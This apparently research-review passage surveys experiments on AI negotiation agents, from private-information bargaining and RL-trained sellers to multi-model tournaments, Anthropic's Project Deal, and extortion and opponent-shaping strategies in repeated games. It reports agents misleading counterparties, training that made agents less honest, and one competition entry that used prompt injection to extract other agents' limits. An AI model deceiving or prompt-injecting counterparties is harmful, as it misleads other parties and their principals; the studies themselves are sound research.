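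When a Qwen3-235B agent's revision included a concession, the agent's own gain was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least for its concessions. Sellers generally moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers held back. DeepSeek-R1's buyers were accommodating too, so the sellers' behavior was more consistent across the two models.

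These measures miss some sensible bargaining. They cover one offer at a time, so a concession that the other side matches in its next message looks one-sided. Price also matters to both sides, so a price cut almost automatically lowers the seller's own gain. But the final contracts support the same conclusion. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded the model or interior got about the same price, within $1,000, as sellers who got their choice.

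In 123 sedan deals from all four versions, the first price that either agent proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weights that the two sides placed on price predicted it only weakly. With good bargainers, the weights would predict the final price better, because a side that cares little about price should give way on it in exchange for something else. The researchers did not assign opening prices at random, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that proposing the first price may matter more than knowing the other side's preferences.

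Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the missing trades by making both agents plan before each offer. The plan had to name a term to concede, a term to demand and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20% with the plan, and the contracts were no more efficient. A contract is efficient if neither side can gain without the other losing, and the average distance from the nearest such contract was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. For uninformed agents without a plan it was 0.084, so the preference lists helped the pair find better contracts, even though the side that held the information did not reliably benefit.

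In one exchange, the two agents' plans conflicted. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller countered with free accessories in return for moving the allowance back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's reply cancelled what the buyer had asked for. Because both agents used the template, the experiment can't show whether a single agent with a plan would beat an opponent without one.

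The prompts may also have led the agents to concede more than they had to. They told both sides that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none, and from turn 16 they urged the agents to converge. The walk-away point was the worst contract the rules allowed, so nearly every contract was above it. An agent whose principal sets a stricter limit might concede less.

### Acting on a belief in a small game

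Bargaining combines several tasks, which makes it hard to tell which one an agent got wrong. Games with two moves isolate one task, choosing a move based on a belief about the opponent. Suppose move A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if it plays B, while move B earns 3 and 6 respectively. An agent that thinks the opponent will play A with 70% probability needs only simple arithmetic to see that it should expect 6.2 points from A and 3.9 from B.

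Sobotka and colleagues found that language models often failed to act on their beliefs, both those decoded from the models' internal activity and those the models stated in words. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. Choosing the best response to its own decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

Part of the cause was a bias toward the letter A, whichever move it labeled. Llama often gave the best move a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. Listing B first did not help, because the bias depended on the letter and not the order. Writing the model's belief into its prompt reduced the bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

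Newer models do better in the simplest games. For GPT-5.4 mini, a best response to its stated belief would have earned more in only 8.5% of games with two moves, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before choosing, mostly stopped showing the letter bias.

### Why hide-and-seek was easier

In the hide-and-seek experiments, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the best place once it knew what its opponent expected. It had only two options, and the result of each round was immediate. But in the car sale, the model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories allow 810 combinations, and the agents also discuss price, delivery, down payment and trade-in. An agent gains nothing from an offer until the other side accepts it, and giving up a term now leaves it less to trade later.

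The two kinds of information also differ in how well they predict what the other side will do. A hide-and-seek opponent's expectations nearly determine its next move, but a counterparty's preferences leave open how it will answer a particular offer. The buyer who faced the halfway seller profited because it could predict the next ask. The informed car agents had no such prediction to guide a search over offers. As remedies, Cosentino and colleagues suggest better models of how the partner will respond, explicit search over sequences of offers, and training on whole negotiations.

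### Better off not knowing

A counterparty's reservation price should be easier to use than a list of preferences, since it is a single number. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this with groceries in *Used Car Salesbots?*. In each of up to six rounds, a buyer and a seller each send a price and a message simultaneously. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint.

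The seller's reservation price for a kilogram of rice was a random amount between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. An informed agent knew both exact prices, while an uninformed agent knew its own price and the other side's range. In all five models tested, the uninformed side took most of the gain, although economic theory for similar games predicts that the informed side will.

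| Model, playing both sides | Buyer's share when only the seller is informed | Seller's share when only the buyer is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

When both sides knew both prices, the split was close to even, with the buyer receiving between 50% and 56%.

The uninformed agents opened with offers that better-informed agents would have considered hopeless. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.90 and the buyer's is $2.30. A buyer who knows this might open at $1.90. If the seller opens at $2.30 and both concede at the same speed, they meet at $2.10 and split the gain evenly. A buyer who knows only the range might open at $1.30. Equal concessions would then lead to $1.80, which the seller can't accept, so the seller stops at $1.90 and the buyer takes the whole gain.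 In the experiments, uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, as though knowing that a deal was possible made them keen to settle.

Informed agents also tried to mislead. A language model judge, GPT-5.2, rated their honesty on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means helpful even against the agent's own interest. Their average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. Uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. A second judge ranked the experiments almost identically,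 although the two judges differed on what counted as lying rather than misleading.

The misleading messages did not help. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage, so an informed seller did better by sending only numbers. For uninformed sellers, removing the messages made no clear difference. Most of the effect therefore came from the offers.

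The effect may not carry over to other settings. The ranges never overlapped, so both agents knew a deal was always possible and an extreme opening carried little risk. Each model also played only against itself, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did not show the effect.

### A supply chain with a known solution

The other side's offers can also reveal what it knows. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a buyer who knows how strong demand for a product is and a seller who knows only how likely each level of demand is. The two bargain over a quantity and a payment, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value.

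This game has a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side's policy is a best response given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the offers allow. The prompts included the payoffs, the odds and the penalty for delay, but not what to offer or how to update beliefs, so Liang and Xu could compare the agents' play with the equilibrium.

Across 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Before losses from delay, their contracts captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and lost 21% to 34% of that gain to the delay, depending on the penalty for waiting. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) and found better contracts. Liang and Xu interpret this as the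 models searching for better terms by making and rejecting proposals. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

The buyer always had the private information, but when models played against themselves, its average share of the gain was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The discount factors stated in the prompt, which specify how much a delayed deal is worth to each agent, had a larger effect. They accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental design could explain. A principal can state any discount factor, however delay really affects it, and may gain more from adjusting this setting than from supplying extra information about the other side.

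### Training agents to bargain

A strong seller can learn how much a buyer will pay by starting high and lowering the price until the buyer accepts. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then cut the gap between its price and its cost by 55% each round, more than any other seller. If its cost were $100, it would ask for about $304, then $192, then $141. It took 77% of the gain in its deals and closed 95.6% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible.

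Bergemann and colleagues tried to teach such skills to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then practiced against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which compared eight attempts at the same negotiation and reinforced the better ones. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but reduced their share again. Bergemann and colleagues blame the scoring, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing price. That distinction mattered because about a third of the scenarios had no price that both sides could accept.

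A score that does separate them worked much better. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one seller negotiates privately with three buyers whose budgets it doesn't know. The budgets are 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price, in random order. All three buyers open at 25–30% of the list price, so their first bids reveal little. The seller can send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer. If it sells at price *P*, with cost *C* and list price *L*, its score is

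min(1, (P − C)/(L − C))

It scores 0 for no deal and −1 for offering or accepting a price below cost, or for breaking certain other rules.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, for 72 steps. In the first 12 steps, it learned not to sell below cost. From then until about step 30, it closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost. After that, it started to hold out for higher prices and sell mostly to the buyer with the largest budget. The table shows results on 128 products the model had not seen in training.

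| Seller | Average score | Deals closed | Share of the room between cost and list price, in completed deals | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.580 | 82.8% | 70% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 0.123 | 68.0% | 18% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B before training | −0.151 | 35.5% | 5% | 57.1% |

For a stroller caddy with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99, the untrained model spoke to one buyer and sold for $19.00. The trained model told all three buyers that it wanted the list price. One of them raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, and the model accepted.

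Liu and colleagues credit the trained seller with probing for budgets, but repeating the list price to every buyer could produce much the same result. To capture 70% of the room on the stroller caddy, a seller must charge about $30, or 86% of the list price. Only the richest buyer could pay that much, because the middle buyer's budget never exceeds 80% of the list price. A seller that keeps repeating the list price will end up selling to the richest buyer without estimating anyone's budget.

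A harder test, in which five buyers had overlapping budgets and chose their own opening bids, fits this reading. The trained model now sold to the richest buyer in 70.7% of its deals, barely more than the 69.1% for GPT-5.1 without reasoning, which usually spoke to only one buyer. The trained model still scored highest, with 0.540 against 0.400 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, because it captured 77% of the room in its deals compared with 42%. Most of its remaining advantage came from holding out for a high price.

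The grocery experiments offer more direct evidence that training can teach an agent to use private information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to maximize its own profit. The price fell by about 45% of the available gain when the trained buyer knew both limits and its untrained opponent did not, and by about 30% when both agents knew them. However, the model had trained on the first situation, which may explain part of the difference.

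The trained agents also became less honest, although the score did not reward deception. On the scale from 0 to 4, honesty fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. The buyers appear to have relied on their messages, since they lost nearly all of their price advantage in a separate test that removed the text. The sellers relied more on aggressive offers. One version of the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer, which had never practiced against a hostile seller, lost money on average.

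## What happens when stronger and weaker agents bargain

When different models bargain with each other, the same few tend to get the better deals. They may be working out how their opponents decide, or they may be using generic tactics that work on almost anyone.

### One style against every opponent

On December 5, 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported that Yale researchers had studied which of five leading models negotiates best. The notice doesn't name the models, but its numbers match the tournament of 2025 models that Bergemann and colleagues published in April 2026, in which o3 was the strongest seller. In that tournament, each model played buyer and seller against all five models, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 products. The prompts included the agent's role, its price limit and expert advice on bargaining, but didn't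 identify the counterparty.

For 400 of the products, some price suited both sides. The table shows each model's average share of the gain from its deals on those products.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining room each round, compared with 47% for o3, but still closed a smaller share of its purchases (86.4%, compared with 98.0% for o3).

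Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's success as price discrimination, which means charging each buyer according to what that buyer will pay. o3 took 88.4% of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. This difference could come from o3 adjusting to its counterparty, but a fixed rule can also produce it. A seller that lowers its price on a set schedule earns more from a buyer who accepts early than from one who waits another round, even if it would make the same offers to any buyer.

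The averages allow a rough check of whether o3 exploited a weakness in Gemini 2.5 Flash that other sellers did not. Sellers as a group took 62.9% of the gain, but 75.7% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.8 points more. Adding those 12.8 points to o3's own average of 77.0% gives 89.8%. If o3 had exploited such a weakness, its actual share should be higher than that, but it was slightly lower. The same calculation comes close to the actual share in three other pairings.

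| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share predicted from averages | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| o3 | o3 | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 39.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 51.6% | 51.5% |

In these pairings, how well a model bargains in general and how easily its counterparty gives way account for nearly the whole result. But if an agent read all of its counterparties equally well, that skill would raise its average, and the check could not distinguish it from general bargaining strength.

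*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) compares the bargaining styles of six models from late 2025. In its price game, the seller valued an item at 40 and the buyer valued it at 60. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a weak buyer, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both seller and buyer.

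Some of these habits would be easy to exploit. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played against themselves, with seller valuations ranging from 20 to 40, the sellers' opening prices clustered at round numbers, especially 50. A buyer who knew this would not take an opening price of 50 as evidence that the seller's valuation was high. The opening price also predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that correlation arises because Ríos and colleagues measured both prices relative to the same two valuations.

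It is less clear that any model noticed such habits in another. Ríos and colleagues also ran a game in which a proposer and a responder negotiate how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. As proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini, its best result against any model. But Gemini averaged 73.8 across all five responders, and GPT-4.1 mini gave up 5.7 more than the average responder, so Gemini would be expected to keep about 79.5 without adapting. The remaining gap of about 4 points could come from adaptation, from two fixed styles that happen to favor Gemini when paired, or partly from chance.

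### When the weaker side makes the mistake

For the other 200 products in the Yale tournament, the seller's cost was higher than the most the buyer could pay, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. When the buyer was o3, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. The averages across all five buyers were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly a fifth as high, so neither seller made any such sales to the other four buyers.

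The pairing mattered here, since the mistake appeared only when a particular buyer met a particular seller. But that doesn't show that o3 modeled those sellers. As a buyer, o3 conceded less per round than any other model, and a seller that doesn't reliably keep to its own limit might go past it only under the most pressure. When o3 was also the seller, it never sold below cost to o3.

A weaker agent can also seriously harm its principal without much pressure. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study in which agents haggled over retail goods. Buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than buyers whose agent was as capable as the seller's. Sellers with weaker agents lost money too. In one negotiation, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent talked the price down to $900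 and bought the phone, going $400 over budget.

On a $1,000 purchase, having a weaker agent would usually cost the buyer about $20, so this one error cost as much as 20 ordinary losses. The seller didn't need to know the buyer's budget. An agent that treats any discount as a success will overspend whenever the seller's opening price is high enough. Ríos and colleagues also note the opposite failure in this study, where some pairs reached no deal even though their price limits overlapped.

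### The same model with different instructions

Unlike these comparisons, a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) kept the model the same and varied the instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write prompts for negotiating agents. The prompts produced 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations. According to MIT's Sloan business school, the study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

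Participants first tested their prompts in practice negotiations and received feedback from a preliminary round. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three negotiations that the participants had not seen. One was over the price of a chair. The other two were over a rental contract and a job contract, where the sides could gain by trading one term for another. The researchers measured how much each agent won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the counterparty was and how many turns the negotiation took. AI agents supplied the satisfaction ratings, which correlated with human ratings at 0.58 in a separate test.

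GPT-4.5 then scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own needs. Agents with warmer prompts won more for themselves across all negotiations by reaching more deals, though in the rental and job negotiations that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often.

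An invented example shows how the two effects combine. An agent that takes 45% of the gain and closes 90% of its negotiations earns 40.5% of the available gain, while one that takes 50% but closes only 70% earns 35%. Warmth is a general style, so an agent can benefit from it without knowing how its counterparty decides. Warm agents asked more questions, and the answers may have helped them, but the study doesn't isolate that effect from the effects of their thanks and positive language. Warmth also wasn't assigned at random, so the prompts differed in many other ways.

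In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered about 120,000 negotiations, the entry that won the most for itself used prompt injection. Its messages contained text that got other agents to reveal what they were prepared to offer, and it then pushed back on any proposal that was worse. This is the clearest case in the competition of a winner using knowledge of a particular loser, although it got that knowledge by making the other agent disclose it rather than by inferring it from the agent's behavior. Counterparties' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of entries, which hurt its overall ranking because satisfaction also counted.

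In the entry with the best combined results, the agent had to write a plan before negotiating that set out its goals, an acceptable price range, a walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. The prompt also included protections against counterparties' attempts to extract the plan. This agent reached a deal 81% of the time. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain, the 93rd for its own gain and the 97th for the counterparty's satisfaction. Because it planned before the other side had written anything, its plan could describe a typical landlord or job candidate but not the particular agent it would face.

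### An office market with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied both the model and the instructions. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 to spend in an online market for used belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone.

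Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and people exchanged the goods their agents had traded there, in 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between the models therefore comes from simulated deals, and nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

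Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times.

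At least some of Opus's advantage over Haiku can't have come from modeling the buyers. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. The $20 difference in asking prices existed before any buyer had replied.

Telling an agent to be aggressive had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

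Project Deal and the MIT experiment tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot in the MIT experiment, where many prompts had been refined through repeated practice and feedback and the sample was large enough to reveal small effects. Project Deal had only 69 participants, and its instructions came from interviews of under ten minutes. A casual request to "negotiate hard" may have little effect, even if a carefully built prompt makes a large difference.

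A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), pointed the same way. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and the researchers reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The market's main weakness, however, was that agents knew too little about what their principals wanted, so even a good bargainer can negotiate for the wrong book. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

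### Losing without noticing

After the four markets closed, Anthropic showed Project Deal participants their results from all four, without saying which market was real or which models were used. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated the deals made by Opus at 4.05 and those made by Haiku at 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with individual deals made by Opus, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

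People also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three.

People missed a difference of two or three dollars, which is unsurprising for secondhand goods with no standard price. They might notice a loss of the same proportion on a car. Still, the result means that a principal's satisfaction is a poor test of whether an agent is losing to stronger ones. It also doesn't show how the loss came about, because the deals would look equally ordinary whether the agent conceded too fast or its counterparty had worked out how it decides.

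### Prompting an agent to consider the other side

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether attention to the counterparty helps. They ran 13 models through negotiation cases from a business-school course, with and without an added procedure in which an agent keeps track of what each side seems to want, then sets goals and tactics for the next round.

In one case, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer with several terms, and the researchers scored the two sides' combined gain. Pairs of students averaged 0.874 on this score.

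| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |

The procedure also helped weaker models catch up in matches between different models, especially when there were several terms to trade. GPT-5 gained little, perhaps because it already did something similar unprompted or because its score was already near the maximum.

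These results are more encouraging than those from the car sale, where a planning template led to more failed negotiations and no better contracts. But the procedure combines inferring preferences with planning, so better inferences may not have contributed to the gains. In cases with several terms, it also reduced the share of correct calculations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 80.0% to 56.8%, possibly because the extra text made the numbers harder to keep track of.

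Zhu and colleagues then had GPT-5 negotiate against students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain in a balanced set of 68 deals. It beat the students both with and without the prompt to consider the other side, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. But the students always played the seller, so part of GPT-5's lead could come from being the buyer.

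The students did better when they negotiated a job offer with seven terms, a type of case they had just received coaching on. In 40 deals against GPT-5, which used the procedure, they took 53.8% of the gain, but that lead was too small to rule out chance.

Lying explains little about which models won when they played each other. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of 39.9%, compared with 11.3% for Grok 4. Models took a larger share when they lied more than their opponents, but Zhu and colleagues estimate the advantage at only 3.2 percentage points for a 100-point difference in lie rate. At that rate, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would add about 1 percentage point.

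### Telling modeling apart from skill

A better experiment would use counterparties that reward opposite tactics, and would control what the agent knows about them. One could be the halfway seller from earlier, which sells for 50 to a buyer who values the item at 90 and refuses to raise its offer. A second seller could keep its price at 100 until the buyer raises its offer, leave after two unchanged offers, and otherwise settle at 75. Holding firm would earn the buyer 40 from the halfway seller and nothing from the second, while splitting the difference would earn it 15 from either.

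| Buyer | Against the halfway seller | Against the seller that leaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds firm | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Always splits the difference | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Relies on a correct label for each seller | 40 | 15 | 27.5 |
| Relies on a label that is always wrong | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

If the experiment included only the halfway seller, it could not distinguish a buyer that always holds firm from one that knows which seller it is facing. With both sellers, the difference between a buyer's earnings under correct and wrong labels measures how much it relies on what it knows about the sellers, so a buyer that ignores the labels shows no difference.

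Hiding the labels tests whether the buyer can work out the seller's type. After a first offer of 50, the halfway seller lowers its price to 75 and the other seller stays at 100. A buyer that notices this difference can choose the right tactic and still average 27.5. The researchers could also switch sellers partway through, to see whether the buyer notices and changes tactics.

Knowing which language model it faces, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, may not help an agent unless it also knows how that model bargains. Records of past negotiations would be a better test. The Yale tournament could add two sets of games, one in which o3 first reads transcripts of its actual counterparty and one in which it reads transcripts of a different model labeled with the counterparty's name. If o3 earned no more with the right transcripts than with the wrong ones, that would be good evidence that it wasn't using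 them to model its counterparty.

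## Steering another agent through repeated play

When two agents interact repeatedly, one can change how the other decides by rewarding some of its choices and penalizing others. The agents don't need to exchange messages, and the method works best on an agent that keeps moving toward whatever brings it more reward.

### Enforcing an unfair split

In 1980, tit-for-tat did best in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and many people concluded that fair strategies win. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can also enforce an unfair split. Their *extortion* strategies guarantee that, over a long game,

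(own average payoff − 1) = *k* × (other player's average payoff − 1)

whatever the other player does. The 1 is what each player earns per round when both defect. The extortioner chooses *k*, which sets how many times larger its gain above that level is than the other player's.

One strategy for *k* = 3 only needs to remember the last round. With the same payoffs as in the earlier examples, it works like this:

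| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Other's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the other cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To see why the relation holds, count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and compare what the extortioner just did with its chance of cooperating next. In every row, the change equals

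[(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1)] / 26

After mutual cooperation, for example, this is (2 − 6)/26 = −4/26, which lowers the chance from 1 to 22/26, or 11/13. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. The expression in brackets must then average zero too, which is the enforced relation with *k* = 3. The other player can raise or lower both averages but can't change the ratio between the gains.

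Against a player that always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4. It earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 per round, and the other player earns (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91.

### Why a learner gives in

The other player gets less than the 3 it would get under mutual cooperation. But the extortioner doesn't offer mutual cooperation, and among the options it does offer, cooperating gives the other player the highest payoff.

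| How often the other player cooperates | Its average payoff | Extortioner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with *k* = 5 playing against a player that experiments and keeps whatever raises its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, this player ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, but they found no exception in a much larger number of runs. They did prove that a longer memory doesn't help against an opponent that remembers only the last round, because any strategy with a longer memory gives the same result as some strategy that also remembers only one round.

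The extortioner's demands have a practical limit. With *k* = 10, the best payoffs are 4.13 for the extortioner and 1.31 for the other player. As *k* grows further, the other player's reward for cooperating shrinks toward zero, so a learner might take a very long time to discover that cooperating raises its payoff.

### When refusing works

A player that recognizes the extortion can refuse by always defecting. It then earns 0.91 points less per round than it would by giving in, while the extortioner earns 2.73 less. Over ten rounds, the refuser loses about 9 points. If the extortioner then switched to fair play at 3 points each, the refuser would earn 1.09 more per round than by giving in, and would be ahead after nine more rounds.

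Refusing an extortioner only makes sense if it can change its strategy. If its strategy is fixed, refusing just makes both sides lose points. To choose the best reply, a player therefore needs to model whether the extortioner responds to losses. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) develops the idea of "unbending" strategies, which can bring about fairness and cooperation when the extortioner is learning.

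In laboratory games between people and computer programs, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) found that extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. This may be because people see less point in punishing a program that won't respond.

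Extortion also fails against another extortioner. If both enforce *k* = 3, each player's gain above 1 has to be three times the other's, which is only possible if both gains are zero. An extortioner also gains nothing above 1 against tit-for-tat, which enforces equal scores. The evolutionary game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out the problem with two extortioners in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). If extortion succeeds, others copy it, and extortioners increasingly meet each other. An agent that deals with many counterparties should care about its total score, and in the same discussion Dyson noted a tournament in which an extortion strategy won many individual matches but had a low total, while a related, more generous strategy won few matches but had a high total.

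### Opponent shaping

Press and Dyson found their strategies with algebra. In *opponent shaping*, an agent instead learns how to influence what another agent learns. The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

An ordinary learner changes its policy settings θ₁ in whatever direction would raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ stands for the other agent's current settings. In effect, it assumes that the other agent will stay as it is. LOLA instead raises

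V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step the other agent is about to take to raise its payoff V₂, and η is the size of that step. Because the step depends on the first agent's settings θ₁, the first agent can choose them partly to influence what the other learns.

Suppose the first agent is 70 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the second cooperates than after it defects. By cooperating, the second agent then loses at most 2 points in the current round and gains at least 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points in the next, so its learning step moves it toward cooperation. An ordinary learner facing a constant defector would have no reason to become this responsive, because there is no cooperation to respond to. LOLA's update takes into account that the second agent would start cooperating if the first became responsive.

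*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers had seen agents that learned independently keep defecting, and were surprised when LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat by themselves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) summarizes the method's practical drawbacks. An agent using LOLA has to know the other agent's learning rule, and it looks only one learning step ahead. It also needs second derivatives, which are noisy to estimate and take far too much computation for a model with billions of parameters.

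M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022) avoids the derivatives by treating the opponent's entire learning process as one long game. An inner agent plays the rounds, and an outer agent adjusts the inner one between episodes to raise the total payoff over many of the opponent's updates. Shaper (2024) merges the two into a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network's inputs cover the current episode, which it needs for strategies such as tit-for-tat, and its memory persists between episodes so that it can track how the opponent is changing.

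### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. In each experiment, two agents built on Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model from 2024, play a simple game repeatedly. Each answers with a single token, such as C for cooperate or D for defect. One is an ordinary learner and the other is the shaper.

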